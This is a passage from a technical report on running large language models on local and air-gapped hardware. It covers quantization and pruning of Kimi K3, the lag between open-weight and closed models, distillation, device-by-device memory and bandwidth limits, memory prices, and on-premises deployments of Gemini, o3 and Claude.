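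qtum used pruning to fit K3 into 512 GiB (550 GB), a common memory size for large workstations and servers. Quantization alone brought the file down to 580 GB. Removing 64 of the 896 experts in each layer brought it to 540 GB. K3's experts are very unevenly used: in one layer, the busiest received 57,948 tokens of the calibration text and the least busy 52. Perplexity rose only from 1.92 to 1.96, which was within the margin of error.

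The margin of error was wide, however, because the test covered just 12 passages of 512 tokens from English Wikipedia. Unlike the scoring used by Lasby and colleagues, qtum's adds up each expert's activity over all tokens, so it tends to remove rarely used experts, even if they are essential for a rare language or a narrow technical subject. Wikipedia text would probably not reveal such a loss. Pruning also doesn't make the model much faster, since each token still uses 16 experts.

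Removing half of K3's experts, as Lasby and colleagues did with K2, would shrink the 594 GB file to about 330 GB. It is uncertain whether the pruned model would still work, because it would have fewer experts to compensate for the rounding errors in those that remain.

### Is there a floor?

Information theory sets a limit on how accurately a given number of bits can store a weight. After a standard mathematical rotation, a model's weights look much like random draws from a bell curve. For such numbers, no method can achieve a mean squared error below

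variance ÷ 4^(bits per weight)

At two bits per weight, the mean squared error can't fall below 0.063 times the variance of the weights. Kim notes that the best current codes already reach 0.069, so better codes can gain very little. Even at the limit, the typical error is 25% of the typical weight at two bits and 50% at one bit. Most further improvement has to come from putting the errors where they do least harm, through calibration and uneven bit widths. The formula limits the accuracy of the weights but doesn't give a threshold at which a model stops being useful.

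The lowest usable precision has kept falling in practice. qtum considered 1.56 bits per weight the lowest usable setting for K3's experts. A 1.125-bit format that kept only each weight's sign and a shared scale produced a 501 GB file with a perplexity of about 500,000, which is useless. Unsloth then reached 1.19 bits per weight by reducing the number of stored patterns from 2,048 to 256. On a large model whose starting figures match those of the 594 GB K3 file, this produced a 466 GB file that had a perplexity of 4.5 and agreed with the original on 66% of tokens. The decline was gradual, but a model that disagrees with the original on about a third of tokens is a doubtful substitute for it.

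Training for low precision from the start allows a lower floor. Researchers describe its cost with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. *QuEST* (2025) uses

error = A ÷ (N × eff)^α + B ÷ D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and eff a factor that depends on the number of bits. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Fewer bits act like fewer parameters: if eff were 0.5, the model would perform like one half its size. Training remained stable even at one bit, but around four bits gave the best results for a given model size in bytes. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, published in 2026, finds that the minimum precision also depends on a network's depth and design, and that a well-designed transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can need fewer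 bits as it gets deeper.

If four bits per parameter is still optimal at much larger sizes, compressing K3 to fit in 594 GB is a poor use of that memory. The same space would hold a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters trained for four bits, which should perform better than a 2.8-trillion-parameter model cut to 1.7 bits per parameter after training. This assumes that a developer has trained the smaller model equally well and published it.

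## How far behind the frontier are models that fit on small hardware?

Someone who wants to run a strong model privately faces two gaps. The best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones, whatever hardware the user has, and the best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. A ministry with its own servers faces only the first gap, while the owner of a gaming PC faces both. Researchers usually express either gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed equally well.

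### The best open-weight models of any size

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first matching its score and the release of its weights. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

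An open model's lag is smallest at release and grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 had scored 368.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model to date and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

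Epoch AI's rule is lenient because it counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model beats it in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure. Epoch finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points.

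Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, close to AISI's four to seven months for cyber tasks. The lag is much larger for some skills. When asked to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

### The best model on one gaming card

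In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It calculated that, at 4 bits per weight and with room for an 8,000-token text, Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 28 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best models under those limits and another to frontier models, and measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

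That estimate is more than a year old. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, level with GPT-5 at its low setting. Gemma 4 31B came out almost eight months after GPT-5, and the lag is longer if another closed model reached 39 before GPT-5 did. The leading closed models scored 57 at the time and the best open-weight model 51, so model size accounted for 9 of the 15 points between Qwen3.5 27B and the frontier.

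In August 2026 the gap narrowed abruptly. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in Kim's compression tests, scored 52 on a revised version of the index. Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below GLM-5.2 and a 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model. The previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38, according to a commenter in anana_'s forum thread on the result. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 55 in a June comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), so Qwen3.8-27B was more than three months behind, though perhaps not much more. In Mozilla's September report, the best single-GPU model is 23 points below the leader, a gap that fits the older Qwen model better than the new one.

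The result looks weaker on harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points on the index's current version, down from 52. Harder tests lower every model's score, so the drop means little by itself, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 36 to Muse Ember, a Meta model that it singles out for its low price. Qwen3.8-27B also depends heavily on long reasoning. It scores 10 with reasoning switched off, and at the highest reasoning setting it takes almost 29 minutes per task on servers that generate 64 tokens a second. A home machine running at half that speed would need about an hour.

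Long reasoning takes up memory too. Epoch calculates that a 20,000-token output would need 15 GiB for the key-value cache instead of 6.6 GiB, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs with smaller caches avoid some of this reduction. An owner can also exceed the limit by keeping most of the weights outside the graphics card. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a 748-billion-parameter model running on one RTX 4090 in a computer with a lot of ordinary memory.

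### Distillation and other reasons small models improve

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, by minimising

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Ordinary training uses only the one token that actually came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good, so the student learns more from each example. A developer who can reach the teacher only through an API usually has to train on the text of its answers.

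Epoch's data show how much small models gained on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' April comparison.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% |
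| Qwen3 8B distilled from a newer R1 | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | by April 2026 | 27 billion | 86% |

Distillation from R1 added 15 points to a model of the same size. Four months later, a model a quarter as large did almost as well, partly because it was built on a better starting model. xAI's closed model Grok 4 reached 87% in July 2025, at most nine months before Qwen3.5 27B reached 86%.

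Large developers also distil from each other's models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Kimi K2.5 in the final training phase of its first model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been out for only about six weeks by then, and was unavailable for part of that time. That could have been long enough to influence the last phase of K3's training, but hardly long enough to produce the whole model. Distillation shortens the lag between open and closed models only after outsiders can use the teacher model.

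### Smaller models for the same ability, larger models at the top

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure the overall effect of better training with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual count, where the effective count is the number of parameters a fixed family of reference models would need to perform equally well. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, developers can match the same ability a year later with about a twelfth of the parameters. The result rests on five common benchmarks and on base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so it may not hold for long agent tasks.

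Developers have used the same advances to build stronger flagship models, which keep growing. Kimi K2 had one trillion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. Kimi K2.6 had 32 billion active parameters, according to Intelligibberish (2026), and K3 has 104 billion. In August 2026, Alibaba released both a small model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, and a flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts at 2.4 trillion parameters.

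The larger a flagship model is, the longer it takes before small hardware can run a model of equal ability. If density doubles every 3.3 months, going from one trillion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090 takes about 15 months, and going from 2.8 trillion takes about 20. Both figures are probably too high, because a mixture-of-experts flagship has less ability per stored parameter than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

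Which trend matters depends on the concern. Some dangers, such as a model finding and exploiting software flaws without help, require only a fixed level of ability. Once a frontier model reaches that level, models small enough to run on a gaming card will eventually reach it too, even if the frontier has advanced by then. Many ordinary tasks also require only a fixed level. Tunguz, an investor, cites a study in which the share of queries that local models handled as well as cloud models rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% two years later. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, however, the side with a data centre can keep using the larger and stronger model.

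### Facts take up space

Small models have improved much more at reasoning than at remembering facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size would gain about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

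By that relation, a model with a hundredth of K3's parameters would score about 30 points lower on factual questions, however recent it was. Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in April. On its test of factual knowledge, which also penalises invented answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, although their overall scores were equal. Qwen's own 397-billion-parameter model scored −30. A model with internet access can make up for some of this missing knowledge by searching the web, but one on an isolated machine can use only the reference material its owner has stored there.

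### How far to trust the scores

Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark can raise its score without making it much more useful. Epoch warned in 2025 that small open models were especially likely to be trained this way, so their lag behind the frontier in real use might be longer than measured.

Private tests are harder to prepare for because their makers do not publish the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the team behind a private test called WeirdML, compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. For each benchmark, the team sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The team suspects that the gap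 is even wider in real work, because developers train most on tasks that are easy to turn into tests.

Part of the gap on private tests may be an artefact of testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in a host's software can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this access could have raised its models' scores.

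It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The WeirdML team finds that it has grown since January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the two closed models that opened the era of agents. But this trend is based on only three eras and mostly on well-known public tests. K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the paper's chosen tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work.

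All these lags are measured from the closed model's release, but its developer has the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release, and estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5. A similar delay for Fable 5.1 would mean that K3.1 Pro came almost seven months after Anthropic first had a model that good. Open developers also hold models back before release, which offsets some of the difference between the companies. Epoch adds that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and its index leaves out unreleased models. The measured lags therefore underestimate the distance to the strongest models in existence. They also don't apply to someone who steals a closed model, who would need only a machine large enough to run it.

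### A forecast for one graphics card

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a 2026 conference talk, Osman predicted that a single 32 GB RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He expects a new, much smaller model to match it, based on the densing law, under which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months. Going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months, which matches his estimate. He also says that the same older graphics card that once ran Llama 2 now runs 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that he considers better than Llama 3 405B. Osman heads a company that sells local AI, and he does not specify a test that would settle the prediction.

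Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index more than a year before the date he forecast. The score may overstate its ability on long, unfamiliar tasks, for the reasons that apply to any public benchmark. The forecast will probably be wrong about factual knowledge, because three years of better training have not increased how much models of a given size remember.

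## Which consumer and embedded devices could host a capable model?

Osman's forecast is about a graphics card made for gaming PCs. Most other devices have less memory than that card, but a few that fit on a desk have far more.

The table lists the largest model each device could run at about ten tokens a second, which is somewhat faster than most people read. At that speed a million tokens take 28 hours. The estimates assume 4.5 bits per weight, a typical figure for 4-bit files, and leave some memory free for the text and the operating system. The last column is the size of Kimi K3's original weights, 1.56 TB, divided by the device's memory. Prices marked with a year are launch prices, and many have risen since.

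| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | Largest model at about 10 tokens a second | K3's size ÷ memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 0.5–8 MB | under 1 GB/s | under 1 W | $2–$10 | a few million parameters | 200,000 or more |
| Industrial controller | under 100 MB | rarely published | 5–50 W | $200–$10,000 | tens of millions | 15,000 or more |
| Home router | 0.25–2 GB | 3–13 GB/s | about 10 W | $50–$300 | 1 billion or less | 800–6,000 |
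| Flagship phone | 12–16 GB | 77–85 GB/s | about 5 W sustained | $800–$1,300 | 8 billion | 100–130 |
| PlayStation 5 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | about 200 W | $499 (2020) | 18 billion | 100 |
| Ordinary laptop | 16–32 GB | 90–150 GB/s | 15–45 W | about $1,000 | 35 billion, mixture of experts | 50–100 |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 (2025) | 40 billion | 50 |
| Jetson Thor robot computer | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $3,499 (2025) | 180 billion, mixture of experts | 12 |
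| DGX Spark desktop | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 240 W | $3,999 (2025) | 180 billion, mixture of experts | 12 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | about 300 W | $22,299 | GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 3 |
| DGX Station desktop | 748 GB | 7,100 GB/s for a third of it, 396 GB/s for the rest | about 1,600 W | about $91,100 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 2 |
| Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios | 2,048 GB | 4 × 1,200 GB/s | about 1,200 W | $89,196 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 0.8 |

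Only the cluster of four Mac Studios can hold K3 as Moonshot published it. Unsloth's 594 GB version is 2.6 times smaller, so every factor in the last column shrinks by the same ratio. This version would fit in the DGX Station's memory, but a phone would still need about 40 times more memory than it has.

### Controllers, routers and phones

A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, used in devices such as thermostats and toys. One hobbyist got a model to write simple children's stories on such a chip at about 19 tokens a second, but that model had only 260,000 parameters, and K3 has ten million times as many.

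Factories and power plants use programmable logic controllers to run pumps and motors on a strict schedule, and even large controllers have less than 100 MB of working memory. Many plants also have industrial PCs, which are ordinary computers in sturdier cases, so they have the same limits as laptops and desktops. A home router has enough memory for a model of up to a billion parameters, which can rephrase a sentence but is of little use for harder tasks.

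Phones are the smallest devices that can run a generally useful model, and many already come with one. Apple said in 2025 that its on-device model had about 3 billion parameters at two bits each, and many of Google's Pixel phones include a small model called Gemini Nano. Developers also publish open-weight models of this size. Remiddi (2026) notes in *Local AI Is Not Enough* that Google's Gemma 4 family ranges from models for phones to one with 31 billion parameters.

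A phone with 12 GB of memory could hold an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 4.5 GB. The phone's memory bandwidth would allow at most 17 tokens a second. But a phone has no fan and can shed only about 5 watts of heat for long periods, so it slows down as it warms up. At 5 watts, a 15-watt-hour battery lasts three hours, long enough for at most 180,000 tokens.

Reading weights from storage lets a device run a model too large for its memory. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page for K3, the developers of Bambini's program report running Kimi-Linear, a 48-billion-parameter mixture of experts, at 8.9 tokens per second within 8 GB of memory. Phone storage is about a third as fast as the drive in the laptop they used. When they ran K3 from a USB drive that read 0.94 GB per second, each token took 13 seconds. Cheap embedded devices often have slower storage than that USB drive.

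A PlayStation 5 has about as much memory as a good phone but five times the bandwidth, so it could in principle run an 18-billion-parameter model at around 40 tokens a second. It is better suited to this than many laptops. However, Sony's system software runs only programs Sony has approved, whereas a laptop's owner can install anything.

Mixture-of-experts models suit an ordinary laptop best. A dense 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB and normally has to be read in full for each token, so a laptop with 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth generates fewer than seven tokens a second. A 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token takes up more memory but can run several times faster.

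### Why fast chips in cars and robots help so little

Nvidia sells the Jetson Thor as the main computer for robots, and a version of the same chip for cars. The Jetson Thor can do about 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 3,800 for every byte it reads from memory. Generating text for one user would therefore leave even more of its arithmetic capacity idle than on an A100. The chip can use that capacity to process camera images in bulk.

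The Jetson's memory matches that of the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop, in size and speed, so tests on the Spark are a good guide to the Jetson's performance. Remiddi measured about 10 tokens a second for a dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on another maker's equivalent of the Spark. A 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached 50 to 70 tokens a second. In principle, a robot could carry a model about as capable as the best ones that fit on a gaming card, but it would run much more slowly.

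In practice the robot needs its computer for other work. Figure, an American robot maker, announced in 2025 that its Helix system runs two models on board. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one controls the body 200 times a second. At one byte per weight, reading the larger model eight times a second would use a fifth of a Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth. A second large model would compete with the first for memory, and any delay this caused could make the robot fall over.

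Drones have the least energy to spare. A camera drone with a 77-watt-hour battery that flies for 45 minutes draws about 100 watts. Running a Jetson Thor at full power would more than double the power draw and cut the flight to about 20 minutes, even ignoring the computer's weight. Designers therefore often choose smaller boards such as the Jetson Orin NX, which has 8 or 16 GB of memory and can hold a model about as large as a phone can.

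Heat and energy matter much less in a parked electric car, which has a cooling system and a battery of perhaps 75 kWh. Its driving computer is mostly idle, and running it at 130 watts for a whole day would use about 4% of a full charge. The remaining obstacle is that carmakers, like phone and console makers, usually design their computers to start only software that carries the maker's digital signature. This stops most owners and many intruders from installing a model, but the manufacturer can still send one to every car in an update.

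### One gaming card

The RTX 5090 has a quarter of the Jetson's memory but more than six times its bandwidth, which suits dense models of around 30 billion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local agents. This version takes up 18 GB, so a 5 GB draft model for speculative decoding fits on the same card, with 9 GB left for the context.

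Remiddi gets 100 to 110 tokens a second from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on his RTX 5090. The weights take up about 22 GB at six bits each, so the card can read them at most 81 times a second. His software must therefore produce more than one token per read, probably through speculative decoding. Even at 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take less than three hours, about as long as K3 takes on eight data-centre chips.

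This is the strongest combination in the table for the price. Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 on one index, and GLM-5.2 needs a machine that costs ten times as much as the card.

### Desktops with large memory

A gaming card can read only its own memory at full speed. In some newer desktops, the graphics processor shares the computer's main memory and can use all of it. The DGX Spark and AMD's AI Max+ 395 chip are both limited to 128 GB of shared memory.

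The Spark is relatively better at processing prompts than at generating text. EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* compares it with the 2025 Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip. The Spark has about four times the Mac's arithmetic speed and a third of its memory bandwidth. EXO Labs, which makes clustering software, proposed splitting a single request between the two machines, with the Spark processing the prompt and the Mac generating the response.

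Apple's newer M5 Ultra chip removes much of the reason for such a pairing. Its peak speed on AI arithmetic is up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's (Apple, 2026), which puts it about level with the Spark. Memory bandwidth rose by half, to 1.2 TB per second, and the maximum memory is still 512 GB. The cheaper M5 Max version of the Mac Studio has up to 128 GB of memory at 614 GB per second, twice the Spark's bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, the M5 Ultra machine measures 7.7 inches wide and deep and 3.7 inches high, and it weighs 8 pounds.

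Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) tests open-weight models on the Mac. Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense 128-billion-parameter model, takes up 158 GB at eight bits per weight with a 65,000-token text. It fits easily, but memory bandwidth limits it to about 9 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model suits the machine better because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The 434 GB version of GLM-5.2 that Morishige tried to stream on his Nvidia desktop would fit entirely in the Mac's memory. If it has around 40 billion active parameters, as GLM-5 does, it could generate at most about 50 tokens a second.

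A single Mac Studio still has slightly too little memory for the largest models. Apple says that Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta, takes up about 493 GB in 4-bit form and does not fit once the memory for intermediate results is added. Unsloth's 594 GB version of K3 is also too large, though the much less accurate 466 GB version would fit.

Nvidia's DGX Station can hold the 594 GB file. It combines 252 GB of the fast memory used in data-centre chips with 496 GB of ordinary, much slower memory, and K3's design suits this split. The weights that every token uses take up about 58 GB of the file and fit in the fast memory, which delivers them in 8 milliseconds. About a third of the experts fit there too, so on average each token needs only about 6 GB from the slow memory, which takes 16 milliseconds. These memory reads limit the machine to about 40 tokens a second. It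 costs almost $91,100, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, so it is a machine for companies and laboratories, although it stands beside a desk and runs from a wall socket.

### Four Mac Studios as one machine

Apple and the software company LM Studio ran Kimi K2.6 on four Mac Studios at Apple's developer conference in June 2026. Moonshot had released the one-trillion-parameter model two months earlier. King of Computer Media's *LM Studio and Apple Partner to Demo 4 Top-Tier Mac Studios* (2026) reproduces LM Studio's announcement, which mentions a preview version of its software and remote access from a laptop and an iPhone. Apple engineers also explain and show a run of K2.6 on four M3 Ultra machines in the conference video *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*.

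Neither first-hand account gives a speed. 金融界's *LM Studio与苹果合作，成功用四台Mac Studio运行万亿参数Kimi K2.6大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions 28 tokens a second but attributes the figure to earlier tests by developers. Those tests probably used a different model. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* credits the same figure to tests published in December 2025 by Jeff Geerling, an engineer who reviews hardware, who was running Kimi K2 Thinking.

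That older model is still a good stand-in because it has the same number of total and active parameters as K2.6. Geerling and Weinbach each tested it on four Mac Studios lent by Apple, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB, worth just under $40,000 together. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) reports around 30 tokens a second, and *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports about 25, with a peak power draw under 450 watts. Two machines are nearly as fast as four. *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios*, a user's guide on Hugging Face, reports an average of 20.1 tokens a second for the related Kimi K2.7 Code on a pair of M3 Ultras. K2.6 probably ran at 20 to 30 tokens a second in June, unless the engineers used 8-bit weights, which would have slowed it down.

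These clusters became practical in late 2025, when a change to Apple's operating system let one Mac read another's memory directly over a Thunderbolt cable, a technique called remote direct memory access. Geerling says this cut the delay per message from 300 microseconds to under 50. At 300 microseconds each, K3's 279 stops per token would take 84 milliseconds and limit the cluster to 12 tokens a second. At 50 microseconds each, they would take 14 milliseconds. Weinbach saw Kimi K2 speed up from 5 to 25 tokens a second.

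The clusters are also limited in size, because no switches exist for this kind of cable and every Mac needs a direct connection to every other. Geerling could join only four. His cluster often crashed or failed to load a model, though he was using prerelease software.

K3 has since run on a similar cluster. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who used four M3 Ultra machines with 512 GB each and an 817 GB version of the model that kept all its experts. The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens a second and generated output at 14.7. It took about four hours to build a web application, long enough to generate at most about 210,000 tokens. A cloud service using closed models finished the same job in about 15 minutes, and both applications worked. Four hours may be acceptable to someone who wants privacy and can leave the machines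 running overnight.

Results on a single 512 GB machine have been much worse. King of Computer Media reports that a company called Pipe Network cut K3 down to 179 of its 896 experts per layer, which gave a 350 GB file. It fitted in the memory of one M3 Ultra but produced only 0.16 tokens a second. The chip can read the entire file more than twice a second, so the software must be causing the slowness, and a better program could run the model many times faster. It is also unclear whether the model is still useful without four-fifths of its experts.

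Four M5 Ultra machines should do better than Ziskind's. Apple reports over 36 tokens a second for Muse Spark Open on such a cluster. With K3 at its original precision, the cluster would take 29 milliseconds per token to read 137 GB at a combined 4.8 TB per second, and the stops would add 14 milliseconds. That would give about 23 tokens a second, or 12 hours for a million tokens, with no loss from compression, though real software will probably be slower.

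Sixteen DGX Sparks have as much total memory as four of these Macs. A commenter on Moonshot AI's download page preferred the Sparks for K3 because Apple had stopped selling the 512 GB Mac, and second-hand ones cost more than the Sparks. However, 16 machines are harder to network than four.

### The price of memory

Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio because of a worldwide memory shortage. The shortage exists mainly because AI companies have bought so much memory for data centres that manufacturers have less capacity for everything else. TechRadar reports that Apple withdrew the 512 GB option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, leaving buyers with at most 96 GB. The 512 GB option returned in November with the M5 Ultra, at a far higher price.

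On the 2025 model, going from 96 GB to 512 GB of memory cost $4,000, or $9.62 per gigabyte. On the M5 Ultra, the same upgrade costs $15,500, or $37.26 per gigabyte, about 3.9 times as much. Higher memory costs are probably part of the reason. TechRadar cites figures from IDC, a market research firm, that put the rise in memory costs at roughly 350% in a year, which is even steeper than the rise in Apple's upgrade price. A complete 512 GB machine now costs $22,299, up from $9,499, and four cost $89,196, up from about $38,000.

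The largest memory option has become disproportionately expensive. The first 160 GB above the basic 96 GB cost $25 per GB, and the next 256 GB cost about $45 per GB. Four machines with 256 GB each therefore cost $43,196, slightly less than two with 512 GB each, and have twice the combined bandwidth. The four can hold Muse Spark Open, K2.6 or Ziskind's version of K3. Holding K3 at its original precision requires the larger memory option or a way to connect more than four machines.

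The hardware for a trillion-parameter model costs more at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier, even though the models and the software have improved. The memory shortage may last. Micron, one of the three big memory manufacturers, said in December 2025 that it expected tight supply to continue beyond 2026, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he saw no relief until 2028. Higher memory prices matter much less to someone whose 27-billion-parameter model fits on one gaming card.

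## What runs on servers cut off from the internet?

A bank or a ministry can buy a server with a strong model already installed, while hobbyists have to assemble their own clusters of Mac Studios. The server can be air-gapped, meaning it is never connected to the internet. Google and Microsoft sell isolated systems with support contracts, and US agencies run closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on classified networks.

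### Closed models on the customer's premises

In 2025 Google announced that customers could run Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own data centres. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* calls it the first proprietary frontier model available this way and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer the same for their latest models. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that the air-gapped version went on general sale that August.

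Sambi (2026) later announced in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the latest Gemini Flash models, Google's smaller and faster line, would run on customers' servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Samsung SDS uses Gemini on Google's on-site system to analyse factory sensor data. In May 2026, Nvidia reported that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers and that SpaceXAI would also bring its models to customers' premises.

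Microsoft sells a version of its Azure cloud that needs no outside connection. Its management software runs on a machine in the customer's building, rather than in Microsoft's data centres as it normally does. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, says that "qualified customers" can run large models on this version. He does not name the models, so his announcement is not evidence that they include OpenAI's newest ones.

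Some of the best-documented cases are in the US government. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced, and OpenAI confirms, that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share Venado for national security work, which includes studying how plutonium ages. o3 was slightly behind the frontier by then, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. It probably needed only a small part of the machine, since 17 of the chips could hold Kimi K3 if each has 96 GB of fast memory, the usual amount for that generation.

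Anthropic's Claude has been available since late 2024 on a platform, run by the software company Palantir, that can handle data classified up to "secret", according to Scientific American. OpenAI has also agreed to supply models for classified work at the Pentagon. These networks have no route to the public internet, but unlike a single server in a locked room, they may connect many users to large data centres.

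### Open-weight models behind the same walls

In June 2026 Palantir introduced a system that lets US agencies run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on air-gapped machines. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that the agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the result. Gheorghe-Roman's talk *AI in the Dark* (2026) describes taking a local language model from demonstration to daily use in an air-gapped defence environment. It covers problems that isolation makes worse, such as making tools work offline and catching false answers without the web.

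Companies can get larger models the same way. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM 5.1 among the open models that Dell offers for its customers' servers. A survey by Dell, which sells the servers, found that 67% of AI workloads run outside the cloud and that 88% of respondents run at least one on their premises. However, the 67% includes workloads on ordinary devices and in rented space in shared data centres. Most of those machines are probably online, and many may not run language models.

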